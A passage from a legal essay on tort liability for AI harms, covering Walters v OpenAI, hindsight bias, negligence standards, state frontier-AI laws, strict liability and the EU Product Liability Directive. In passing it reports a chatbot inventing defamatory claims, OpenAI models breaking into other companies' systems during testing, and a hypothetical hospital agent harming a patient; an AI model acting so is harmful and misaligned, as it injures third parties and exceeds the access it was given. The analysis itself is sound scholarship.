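Only the ground about fault bears on the error-rate argument. Under Georgia defamation law, a publisher is negligent if it falls short of what a reasonable publisher with the profession's usual skill and experience would have done. Cason found no evidence of what procedures such a publisher would have followed in OpenAI's place, or that OpenAI had failed to follow them. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* notes that Walters offered no deposition testimony, documents or expert report to show negligence.

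OpenAI's expert described its efforts to reduce hallucinations (made-up claims stated as fact, such as the one about Walters) as "industry-leading", and Walters did not try to rebut him. Besides finding that Walters had failed to prove his case, Cason also found that OpenAI "exercised reasonable care in designing and releasing ChatGPT" (Bar and Bench, *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*, 2025). She relied on the company's work to reduce hallucinations and its repeated warnings to users.

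Walters mainly complained that OpenAI had known about the problem. In *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, Walters (2025) cited a public remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers less than anybody on Earth did. Walters compared the company to a neighbourhood gossip who admits that a rumour may be false and then repeats it.

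Cason did not accept that a developer is negligent because it knows its model tends to make mistakes. "Such a rule would impose a standard of strict liability, not negligence," she wrote, in a passage Goldman quotes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. Under Walters's theory, she reasoned, any developer that ran a large language model would be liable for its mistakes, "no matter the care it took to reduce the risk of errors".

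She drew a similar distinction when she considered actual malice, the stricter fault a public figure such as Walters has to prove. OpenAI knew that ChatGPT sometimes invents things, but according to AEI, a Washington think tank, she found no evidence that OpenAI's staff could have known that this particular answer about Walters was likely to be untrue.

Cason's reasoning about known tendencies seems right, and it fits Weil's observation that plaintiffs cannot simply argue that a developer should not have released its system. Cason's finding of reasonable care deserves less weight, because she had an expert's report from one side and no evidence from the other to weigh against it. In its short discussion of the elements of libel, Walters's brief asserted that OpenAI had not even denied being negligent, and that negligence is ordinarily for a jury to decide.

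Goldman, who thought the lawsuit was terrible, draws only limited lessons from the ruling. He worries, among other things, that OpenAI is so dominant that it more or less sets the industry standard the court used to judge it. This would matter less in an ordinary injury case, where following industry custom does not settle whether a company took reasonable care. The ruling also comes from a trial court applying Georgia defamation law, so other courts do not have to follow it, especially in a case about a patient's death.

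The warnings may count for less in other cases too. Tedone (2026), in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, points out that Riehl knew ChatGPT's limits and that courts may give disclaimers less weight as people come to trust AI more. The warning protected Walters's reputation to the extent that it made Riehl sceptical. In a hospital, the staff receive the warning but the patient suffers the injury, so the warning will protect the patient only if someone with the time and knowledge to check the machine does so.

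*Brief of Amicus Curiae Technology Law and Policy Clinic* (Musser, Wang and Karr, 2024), which supported neither party, offered a better reply to the error-rate argument. The clinic, part of New York University's law school, urged the judge to avoid both sides' all-or-nothing positions and ask whether OpenAI could have used an alternative design that would have prevented the false statement, according to Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case* (2025).

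In Riehl's case, an obvious alternative was a version of ChatGPT that kept saying it could not open the link, as it had already told him. That version would not have accused Walters of anything. Perhaps OpenAI could not have built it in 2023 without making ChatGPT refuse too many reasonable requests, but an expert for Walters could have addressed that question.

The same approach works for the tumour detector. A patient whose tumour it missed can ask why the developer settled for 1 per cent and whether a cheap change would have lowered that figure. She can also ask who the 2,000 patients are. If most have something in common, as the people the skin-cancer app failed did, the average is little evidence of how carefully the developer treated them. A single error may still be slight evidence of carelessness if careless firms' systems fail much more often, but nobody can tell how slight from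 the error alone.

### How failures look afterwards

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how likely it was beforehand. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. It is a problem for negligence law because juries already know what happened when they decide what a defendant should have foreseen.

In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested how much knowing the outcome affects people's judgments about a precaution. They gave two groups the same background information about the risk of a river flood. One group decided in advance, as if at a public hearing, whether a city should pay to keep an operator at a drawbridge during the winter as a precaution against flooding. The other group learned that the city had declined to pay and that a flood had followed, then decided whether the city had been negligent. In the first group, 24 per cent thought the precaution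 worth taking, while 57 per cent of the second group found the city negligent for not taking it.

Those who knew about the flood also gave higher estimates of how probable it had been. Knowing about the disaster had raised their estimate of P in Hand's inequality, although P is supposed to be the probability before the disaster. A judge's instruction warning another group about hindsight made no detectable difference.

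AI developers have particular reason to worry about being judged in hindsight, because researchers have published so many descriptions of AI failures that a plaintiff's lawyer should be able to find a paper that seems to predict almost any accident. The jury will probably hear about that paper, but not about the many other warnings that were available before the release, most of which never came true for the product.

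Kamin and Rachlinski's experiment shows that knowing the outcome changes people's judgments a great deal, but not which group's judgments were closer to the truth. The participants who decided in advance may have underestimated the risk of a flood. They also had no money at stake, whereas a developer deciding whether to delay a release has strong incentives to think that the risk is small.

Hindsight bias also matters less when somebody wrote the risk down at the time, because a juror can read the dated report instead of imagining what the developer knew. Nguyen and colleagues criticise OpenAI for resuming its tests two days after a serious security alert, and their criticism relies on what OpenAI knew at the time. The bias is a better defence for a firm that ran sensible tests and found nothing. Even then, a court could ask an expert to assess the firm's test plan without telling her how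 the system failed.

### Accidents without a culprit

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents even if nobody makes an error that deserves much blame. These systems are complex, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see. They are also tightly coupled, so one failure quickly causes the next and people have little time to intervene. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, though they may be rare.

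Perrow's leading example was Three Mile Island. A relief valve stuck open while an indicator in the control room suggested that it had closed. Maintenance workers had left other valves shut, which blocked the backup water supply. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Each of these problems was fairly ordinary, but together they damaged the reactor's core. Perrow objected to official investigators' emphasis on the operators' mistakes, which he thought were clear only to people who already knew about the stuck valve.

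Perrow also argued that safety devices can make matters worse by adding more parts that interact. Selbst describes a medical example from Michael Greenberg and Susan Ridgely, who studied software that alerts doctors to dangerous combinations of drugs. The software gives so many alerts that doctors start to ignore them or turn them off, and it records when they do, which a patient's lawyer can use later. A nurse who must approve every change a scheduling agent proposes may end up in the same position.

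How well the theory fits AI depends on what the AI is connected to. Riehl's conversation with ChatGPT was not tightly coupled to anything, and he had all the time he needed to check the answer. The hospital agent fits better because it draws on patient records, staff rosters and operating-room schedules, and a change in one of them can affect a dozen patients before anyone notices.

Even there, somebody chose to make the connections. Perrow did not conclude that nobody was responsible for normal accidents. He wanted society to weigh each technology's potential for catastrophe against its benefits and the alternatives. He thought society should abandon nuclear power but could keep chemical plants and airliners and make them safer. Perrow thus shifts blame from the operators towards whoever decided to build and run the system, much as Abungu does with what he calls abstraction choices.

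Negligence law can adopt only part of Perrow's argument. A court that hesitates to call the release of ChatGPT negligent will also hesitate to call it negligent to use a scheduling agent at all. It can more easily examine how tightly the hospital and the developer coupled the agent to everything else. They could have made each postponement wait an hour before taking effect, or limited the number of patients the agent could move in a day. Such precautions do not require anyone to predict the accident, and they add less complexity than another layer of alerts.

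### California's ban on the autonomy defence

California has ruled out one version of the argument that nobody is to blame. Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code (2025), added by AB 316 and effective January 1, 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not assert as a defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. So neither the hospital nor the developer could tell a jury that it was not responsible because the agent had acted on its own.

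Legislators acted mostly as a precaution. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of the bill, cites no defendant who had succeeded with such a defence. Its example of an attempt is a case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could book a full-fare flight to his grandmother's funeral and apply for a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A British Columbia tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him about 812 Canadian dollars.

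The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had a more practical objection. They feared that judges would read the bill as excluding any evidence about how an AI system behaved, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The California Legislature (2025) amended the bill on September 2, and the final version expressly protects that evidence. A defendant may still present any other affirmative defence (one it has to raise itself) and argue that somebody else was partly to blame. The intention is clear enough, although the wording is a little untidy because the plaintiff normally has to prove causation and foreseeability.

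*Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), a press release from the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, quotes Krell, who wrote the bill, calling it "a simple but powerful guardrail". But the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, told the committee that the bill would not make a plaintiff's case easier to prove.

Most of the arguments for the view that a failure shows nothing about care therefore remain available in California. The statute would not have changed the reasoning in *Walters*, which relied on OpenAI's precautions and Walters's lack of evidence rather than on ChatGPT's autonomy. A developer can still warn the jury about hindsight or explain how several small faults combined. It most clearly loses the argument that the system's own behaviour was a superseding cause.

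It is less clear whether the statute allows Karnow's argument. The statute forbids a developer from defending itself by blaming its agent's independent decision, but it allows evidence about foreseeability, including an explanation of why nobody could have predicted that decision. An engineer could give nearly the same testimony for either purpose, so judges will probably have to tell jurors that they may use it to decide what the developer could have known, but may not treat the agent as the party at fault.

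The hospital agent's developer could also blame the hospital, which connected the agent to its records and decided how much supervision it needed. As Kowert explains, a jury can divide the fault between them by percentage. In states that keep the full rule of joint and several liability, the family could collect all of its damages from either one and let the two settle their shares.

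## The view that the developer's work should be judged, not the outcome

Mark Walters lost his case against OpenAI partly because he had no evidence of what a careful developer would have done differently. Some scholars think a negligence case about AI should start with that evidence. They would look at how the developer chose its data, what it tested, what it found and what it changed before release. In their view, the injury gives the victim a reason to sue but is a poor guide to whether anyone was careless.

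### The people who build AI

The main advocate of this view is Bryan Choi, a law professor at the University of Colorado who studies software safety. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024), he argues that most approaches to AI safety examine the technology and overlook the people who build it. The EU's AI Act, for instance, ties some duties to the amount of computing power used to train a model, and some writers have compared AI systems to children or wild animals. Choi thinks this lets engineers "dissociate themselves from the harms they impose on others". He wants courts to ask whether the engineers were careful enough when they designed, tested, released and maintained the system. Their employer would usually pay the damages, since firms are liable for what their employees do at work. Choi worries, however, that firms could avoid some of this liability by hiring contractors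 to compile and clean their data.

Much of a developer's work leaves a record. As Choi explains in *AI Malpractice* (2024), an engineer begins by choosing a type of neural network and setting its hyperparameters, such as how far the weights move after each round of training. No theory predicts the best settings, so engineers rely on trial and error and on what has worked before. Other people collect, label and clean the data, and the team may enlarge a small dataset by adding flipped or rotated copies of its images. If the team doesn't like the trained model, it changes the settings or the data and trains again.

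The team then tests the finished model on data it held back from training, usually between a fifth and a half of the total, and counts the errors. Choi thinks this gives a court better evidence of care than it could get for ordinary software. Ordinary software can fail anywhere on any path through its code, and nobody can test every path. A neural network is a smooth mathematical function, so its results on a well-chosen sample are a reasonable guide to its results on similar cases.

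He admits that the held-back data may not resemble the real world, and that a generative system's output is harder and more expensive to check. His argument therefore suits a tumour detector better than a hospital agent. Even for the detector, a low error rate is evidence of care only if the developer chose the test images carefully, since the maker of the skin-cancer app also had excellent test results.

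Smart, Grimm and Hartzog (2021), in *An Education Theory of Fault for Autonomous Systems*, take a similar position on robots. They accept that developers can't make an autonomous system fully predictable. But developers do control how much they test it and how clearly they explain its limits to its buyers and users. One of their examples is the 2016 crash that killed Joshua Brown. His Tesla was on Autopilot and, as they describe it, the sensor system mistook a truck for a cloud. Perhaps the designers should have tested it on white objects lit from behind, but Smart and colleagues also ask how many more such cases there are and how anyone would list them.

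It is hard to judge a developer's testing fairly after an accident, because by then everyone knows which test was missing. This is less of a problem when the developer could have found the missing case by learning about its customers. In 2015 a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea sucked in the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor. Smart and colleagues suggest that the designers may not have thought of this, since sleeping on floor mats is more common in Asia than in Europe or the Americas. But a company can easily find out how people sleep in the countries where it sells vacuum cleaners.

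### How much care is enough

A developer can always run one more test, so a court needs a way to decide when stopping was reasonable. The usual starting point is the inequality B < P × L, which Learned Hand wrote in *United States v. Carroll Towing*. In that case, a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank after the man in charge had been away for 21 hours. Hand decided that the harbor was so busy with wartime traffic that the owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours.

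The same calculation applies to an AI developer. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a model has a fault that will cause $20 million of injuries, which is an expected loss of $1 million. A $200,000 test would catch the fault 80 per cent of the time, averting $800,000 of the expected loss. A developer that skips the test is negligent, because it saves $200,000 by exposing other people to four times as much expected harm. The law would not require a $50 million redesign that achieved the same reduction, because the redesign would cost more than the injuries themselves.

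The experts in such a case could argue about whether P was above 1.25 per cent without having to agree that it was 5 per cent. Above that threshold, the test is worth its price, since 0.0125 × 0.8 × $20 million is $200,000. They would also have to consider how much each further precaution adds. If P was 5 per cent, the expected loss remaining after the first test is $200,000. A second test that caught half of the remaining faults would avert $100,000, and the developer could reasonably skip it if it cost more than that. B also has to include the expected cost of repairing the model or delaying its release, because a test prevents harm only if the developer acts on the result.

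In a real case, the developer's budgets would show what the test cost, and a machine-learning expert would estimate how often it catches the fault. To estimate P, the lawyers would look at the developer's test results, its records of earlier incidents and the history of similar systems. Doctors and economists would put a value on the injuries. The plaintiff has to get much of this evidence from the developer through discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over relevant documents, and she has to pay her own experts. The jury will mostly hear each side's account of how obvious the danger was and how cheap the precaution would have been.

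### When a whole industry lags behind

A developer that skipped a test may reply that its competitors skip it too. Hand rejected this argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast met a gale, and two of the barges sank. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their masters missed weather reports that would have sent them to shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand held the tugs responsible because a receiver was cheap and reliable, and because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting such devices.

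Industry custom is still useful evidence, especially against a firm that falls below it. If most developers take a precaution, it is hard for another to argue that it was impractical. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung write in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that courts generally treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence.

Choi applies the same rule to AI engineers. A reasonable engineer knows the techniques in common use, and a hobbyist can't plead ignorance of them any more than a new driver can plead inexperience. How much someone is expected to know depends partly on their job. A court might expect a model's designer to know as much as someone with a doctorate in machine learning, and compare a person who cleans data with a high-school or college graduate. But Choi would not expect anyone to use research that is not yet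 well established in practice.

This is compatible with *The T.J. Hooper*. Radios were new to most tugs, but they were not experimental, and anyone could buy one. A plaintiff who wants to use the case against an AI developer should look for a precaution that already works somewhere, such as the approval step that would have let a nurse stop the hospital agent, rather than a newly published method.

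### The malpractice standard

Courts treat doctors and lawyers differently from most other defendants. In an earlier Communications of the ACM column, *Software Professionals, Malpractice Law, and Codes of Ethics*, Choi compares a doctor with a home inspector. If the inspector misses a serious defect, the jury may decide that the industry's standard checklist was inadequate. If a doctor injures a patient, the jury may ask only whether she followed practices that her peers accept. Under that rule, the tug owner in *The T.J. Hooper* would probably have won. English courts have a little more discretion. Since *Bolitho* (1997), a judge can reject a body of medical opinion that does not withstand logical analysis.

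Choi calls this the customary care standard. It can be stricter or more lenient than ordinary negligence, depending on what the profession expects of its members. A doctor may follow a school of thought that most of her colleagues think is wrong. Experts normally have to testify about the custom, and many states require a member of the profession to certify that a claim has merit before it can proceed. But clients cannot sign away a malpractice claim, and they can recover purely financial losses that ordinary negligence law would exclude.

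The two standards could lead to different verdicts on the skin-cancer app. Suppose that when its engineers built it, most teams in the field measured only average accuracy. Under ordinary negligence, a jury could decide that all of those teams should have measured accuracy on dark skin separately. Under the malpractice standard, the engineers would probably win if they could show that respected colleagues worked the same way, because that standard would only require them to keep up with the field.

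Choi thinks this deference makes sense only if the science is uncertain enough to require judgement, competent people will still have bad outcomes, and society cannot do without the service. Medicine meets all three conditions. Even competent surgeons lose patients, and jurors who could second-guess every operation would find fault too easily. The judge in *Walters* worried similarly about holding a developer liable for errors that it could not eliminate. Malpractice law addresses this worry by letting experts define a minimum level of competence, and a defendant who falls below it is still liable.

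AI meets these conditions less clearly. Bad outcomes are certainly unavoidable. As for judgement, Choi found that engineers choose many settings by folk wisdom, but from a fairly narrow range. He thought much of the work might eventually become standardised enough for ordinary negligence. He also did not think AI was an essential service yet. He compared it to aviation in the 1930s, when the American Law Institute classed flying as ultrahazardous, and he preferred strict liability for the near term. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, agreed with him. Later in 2024, Choi wrote in his essay on negligence that "fault should be the default". AI is much more common now, which weakens the comparison with early aviation, though many widely used products are not essential.

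A court also can't defer to custom unless there is one. Choi's evidence of agreement among AI engineers is mostly about how to make a model perform well. For example, nearly all of them use some version of the same training method. A jury can't use that to decide how rarely an agent must make dangerous mistakes in testing before it is released to a hospital. Medicine has rival schools too, but each can point to a body of practice and results. Choi hopes lawsuits would make AI experts state their customs in court, and he would like someone to compile a list of the worst practices, as organisations have begun to do in cybersecurity.

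When Choi wrote his column, every court to consider the question had refused to treat software developers as professionals. In the leading case, *Hospital Computer Systems v. Staten Island Hospital* (1992), the judge listed things that developers lacked, including licences and a system of discipline. Choi thinks that such lists reflect old ideas about which jobs are respectable, and that courts should look at the nature of the work. Sharma (2025) notes that he stops short of proposing to make AI engineering a profession in advance.

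### Voluntary standards

For now, a jury would judge an AI developer by the ordinary standard of reasonable care, and lawyers would look for documents to show what that standard requires. The best known is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. Choi doubts that it will do much to clarify the standard. NIST lists broad aims such as safety, resilience and fairness, but leaves the choice of measurements and thresholds to "human judgment" and acknowledges a "current lack of consensus" on how to measure the risks.

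A plaintiff could still use NIST's framework against a developer that measured nothing. It would be much less useful against one that ran a few tests and judged the results acceptable, because that developer could say it had followed the framework. Carmakers have a more specific safety standard in ISO 21448, and some legislatures have passed laws on biased decisions, but neither specifies how much testing is enough for a general-purpose agent.

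### The frontier AI laws

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers of large AI models to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Choi called the bill a step in the right direction. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it three days after Choi's essay appeared, then convened a working group to draft a new policy, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recounts in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). In September 2025 he signed SB 53, which mainly requires disclosure.

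*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) contains no general duty of reasonable care. The law's main duties apply to firms with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. A firm that breaks its framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

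New York's RAISE Act is very similar and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its penalties rise to $3 million after a first violation, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies its annual independent audits, which begin in 2028, as the main difference from the other two laws.

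None of the three laws gives an injured person a new right to sue. In California, only the attorney general can seek the penalties, although employees can sue if a developer retaliates against them for reporting certain dangers. New York expressly creates no private right of action, and neither does Illinois, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). But victims can still bring an ordinary negligence claim. Under California's law and the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the new duties add to those under other laws. New York also lets a developer argue that another "person, entity, or factor" was responsible, and some developer will probably argue that its model was such a factor.

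In an ordinary claim, the plaintiff can sometimes prove carelessness by showing that the defendant broke a safety law. If a driver runs a red light and hits someone, nobody needs to debate what a reasonable driver would have done. Lawyers call this negligence per se, and it generally applies when the law was meant to prevent that kind of accident and protect people like the victim. In New York, violating a state statute can establish negligence. In California, it creates a presumption of negligence that the defendant can rebut, and in Illinois it is evidence of negligence that the defendant can answer by showing that it acted reasonably.

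The frontier AI laws fit this doctrine badly. All three define a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A court would probably decide that the laws were not meant to prevent the death of one heart patient. Even for a large enough disaster, the statutes set no fixed level of care. They only require the developer to follow a document it wrote itself, so a developer that promised very little would have few commitments to break.

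Legislators may have helped plaintiffs in a smaller way. In both California and New York, they recorded a finding that the major developers had already made publishing these frameworks "an industry best practice", so a large developer that hasn't published one could hardly claim that nobody in the industry does. But the finding doesn't settle whether any particular framework is good enough.

Courts often let juries hear that a firm broke its own rules, but they do not normally treat those rules as the legal standard, partly because that would give firms a reason to write weaker ones. New York courts will not accept a firm's violation of its own rule as evidence of negligence if the rule required more than reasonable care.

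Suppose the hospital agent's developer had a published policy of testing every update on old patient records, but skipped the test for the update that moved the heart patient down the list. The policy alone would not win the family's case, but they could use it to show that the developer knew about the danger and considered the test practical before the patient died. The developer would then have to explain why it skipped a precaution it had chosen for itself.

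## The view that fault is the wrong test

Suppose instead that the hospital agent's developer ran every test a careful firm would have run, and the agent still moved the heart patient down the list. Under negligence law, the developer would owe the family nothing. Some scholars think the developer should pay whether or not it was careless.

The main argument for this view is that negligence law makes a firm pay only for harm that reasonable care would have prevented, and leaves victims to bear the rest. If nobody knows how to control a technology, victims may bear most of the harm. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care in using AI agents can't eliminate the risk to third parties.

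In the earlier example of a developer deciding how much to test a model, an expected loss of $200,000 remained after the one worthwhile test, and a second test would have cost more than the harm it averted. Under negligence law, the victims bear the remaining loss. Under strict liability, the developer bears it, but would still skip the second test because paying for the injuries it would prevent costs less than running it.

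So strict liability affects whether the model is worth releasing, but it does not necessarily make the developer more careful. If the developer expects to earn $150,000 after paying for the first test, it will release the model under negligence law but not under strict liability.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

Gabriel Weil's essay *Your AI Breaks It?* argues that courts should treat frontier AI much like blasting or keeping a pet tiger. In his opening examples, a neighbour whose blasting hits you with rubble, or whose tiger bites off your hand, must compensate you even if they took reasonable precautions.

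Under Section 20 of the Third Restatement of Torts, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. The Second Restatement, which many courts still follow, lists six factors, including whether the activity suits its location and how valuable it is to the community. A judge decides whether an activity qualifies. Foreseeability still matters, but only for the activity's general risk, and the plaintiff does not have to identify a precaution that the defendant missed.

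According to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, courts could apply the doctrine to training and deploying systems with "unpredictable and uncontrollable properties", or state legislatures could tell them to. In *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (2024), Weil, Pistillo and colleagues recommend strict liability for some harms but possibly lighter rules for technologies that are demonstrably safer, such as future self-driving cars. They expect capability failures, such as a car misreading a road, to become rarer as the technology improves. Alignment failures may become more damaging, because a system with the wrong goals is more dangerous when it is more capable.

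The common-usage condition is a serious obstacle for Weil. Under a comment in the Third Restatement, an activity can be in common usage even if only one company carries it out, as when an electricity company's wires reach most homes. The fact that only a few firms train frontier models therefore may not help Weil. A chatbot that most people use at work looks more like electricity than like a tiger. Weil's argument better fits an experimental model that is still in the laboratory.

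Courts also ask whether care would have prevented the harm. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a tank car leaked a toxic, flammable chemical in a rail yard near Chicago. Judge Posner still refused to hold the shipper strictly liable. He saw no sign that the leak could have happened without carelessness, so he thought negligence law could deal with it.

This case is a problem for Keith Porcaro's argument in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026). Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke, wrote the article in July after OpenAI's models broke into other companies' systems. He argues that, by the developers' own account, models are getting better at hacking and their guardrails will always be imperfect. He suggests that the company hosting a model and the person using it might be jointly and severally liable for the harm. Courts would then no longer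 have to work through cutting-edge research to decide what reasonable care required.

Porcaro calls the OpenAI break-ins a "perfect example", because the company tested an advanced model with few safeguards and took nearly a week to realise what it had done. But a plaintiff would use these same facts to prove negligence, and a court could not tell from them whether a careful laboratory would have had the same accident. Porcaro's general argument may still be right, but he needs a case in which good safeguards failed.

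He also acknowledges that the doctrine traditionally covers physical harm rather than financial loss or stolen data. He thinks that courts might extend it to these losses, especially if a cyberattack also causes physical harm, and that state legislatures could act themselves. English law offers even less, because its nearest equivalent, the rule in *Rylands v. Fletcher*, protects interests in land and doesn't cover personal injury. The heart patient's family therefore could not use it.

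### Defective designs

Product liability makes a commercial seller pay for injuries from a defective product. If one bottle in a batch has a crack, which lawyers call a manufacturing defect, the bottler is liable however careful it was. AI systems rarely have such defects, because every copy of a model is the same. When a model injures someone, it has usually worked as built, so the plaintiff has to prove that the design was defective. Some courts, however, will infer a defect from certain malfunctions.

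Courts must first accept that software is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida treated the chatbot app Character.AI as a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas it expressed. Most American courts then ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, though some ask what an ordinary consumer would expect.

A great deal depends on what the court compares the system with. Suppose that the tumour detector that misses 1 per cent of tumours competes with radiologists who miss 3 per cent and a rival product that misses 0.7 per cent. Its developer could have lowered its own rate to 0.9 per cent by spending another $1 million on training. Among 200,000 patients with tumours, the results would be:

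| Comparison | Tumours missed | Difference from the detector's 2,000 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Radiologists | 6,000 | 4,000 more |
| Rival product | 1,400 | 600 fewer |
| The detector after a redesign | 1,800 | 200 fewer |

The detector looks excellent compared with the radiologists, but comparing it only with them would excuse the developer for leaving out a change that costs $5,000 for each extra tumour found. An average can also hide strange mistakes. A self-driving car may crash less often than people do and still hit a truck that almost any driver would have seen. A court would then have to decide whether to compare the car with human drivers across all their driving or only at the moment of the crash.

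Comparing the detector with its rival, though seemingly fairer, would make every product except the safest one defective, even if the gap was tiny. The maker of the safest product would have little reason to improve it. The rival may also find more tumours because it flags more scans, which raises more false alarms and sends more healthy people for biopsies.

The comparison with a redesign is closest to American law and probably the most sensible of these, but it is expensive to prove. Retraining a model to fix one kind of error can create another, so the plaintiff's expert would have to show that the new version would be safer overall. And a court that weighs the cost of a redesign against the injuries it would prevent is again applying something very like Hand's inequality.

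Product liability still differs usefully from negligence because the court examines the product rather than the engineers' conduct. A firm that bought badly labelled data therefore can't defend itself by showing that it chose its supplier carefully. But the heart patient's family might find it about as hard to prove that a better design was possible as to prove that the developer missed a precaution.

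### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) makes this easier. It expressly covers software, including AI systems, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, while the 1985 directive continues to govern older ones. Individuals can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, and loss of data they do not use for work at all. Companies cannot claim for their own losses.

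A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Claimants normally have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the directive helps them with several presumptions:

- A court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered, if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction causes the damage during foreseeable use.
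- It presumes causation if the claimant has established a defect and the damage is of a kind that typically results from it.
- It presumes a defect, causation or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure, and the claimant shows that they are likely.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. The heart patient's family would probably rely on the last one, because a wrong place in a queue is a less obvious malfunction than an exploding battery. They would still have to show that a defect was likely, and courts have not yet decided how much evidence that takes.

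A user of the skin-cancer app would have a stronger claim under the directive, which requires courts to consider the needs of a product's intended users. A dark-skinned buyer is entitled to expect the app to work on dark skin. Showing that competitors also measured only average accuracy would not help the developer.

Companies generally keep a defence similar to unforeseeability. They can avoid liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, although member states may remove this defence for some products. The skin-cancer app's developer could not use it, since a simple subgroup test would have revealed the problem. The developer of an agent with an unfamiliar alignment failure would have a better chance. So the directive may still leave some victims uncompensated when nobody could have discovered the defect.

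The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems, presume a breach of duty if the defendant refused, and in some cases presume that a proven fault had caused the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it later did. Someone who loses a job or a loan because of a biased model therefore gets little help from either directive and has to rely on discrimination law or national fault rules. In England, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 still follows the older directive, and it is unclear whether software sold on its own counts as a product.

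### Objections to strict liability

Strict liability can keep useful systems off the market. In the earlier example, the developer would have earned $150,000 from the model but expected to pay $200,000 for injuries, so it held the model back. If users would have gained $500,000 beyond what they paid, that decision left society worse off.

The problem is worse if the law treats people more gently than machines. Radiologists who miss 6,000 tumours pay only for the ones they missed carelessly, while the maker of a detector that misses 2,000 would pay for all of them. A hospital might find it cheaper to keep using the radiologists, even though they miss three times as many tumours. This is a good reason for the lighter rules that Weil and his colleagues suggest for safer vehicles, and it probably applies to some medical tools too.

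Strict liability also does too little about the worst disasters. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large to compensate. He would therefore add punitive damages to smaller cases. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $1 trillion of harm that nobody could pay for. The expected loss is $1 million. If the model also has a 1 per cent chance of a small accident that reveals the same danger, punitive damages of $100 million for that accident would add the same $1 million to what the developer expects to pay. Weil would also require more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's summary of his talk, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*.

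Punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness, so fault would still matter under strict liability unless courts accepted Weil's proposal to drop that requirement. Fault would also matter to the public, because people who hear that a developer has paid damages for a death usually want to know whether it did something wrong. A court can impose strict liability without deciding that, and the developer might settle before anyone outside the company reads its test reports.

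Supporters of strict liability could make more of its advantage for disclosure. A developer that has to pay for the harm whether or not it was at fault loses less by publishing an honest system card, though a record of ignored warnings could still lead to punitive damages.

### Federal proposals at the end of 2026

By early December 2026, Congress had not enacted a general liability law for AI. The Democrat Richard Durbin and the Republican Josh Hawley introduced the US Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) in September 2025, and it went to the Judiciary Committee. At the end of August 2026, PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed the bill's status as introduced. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, the bill would apply product liability law to AI and let the US attorney general, state attorneys general and private parties sue developers. States could keep stronger protections.

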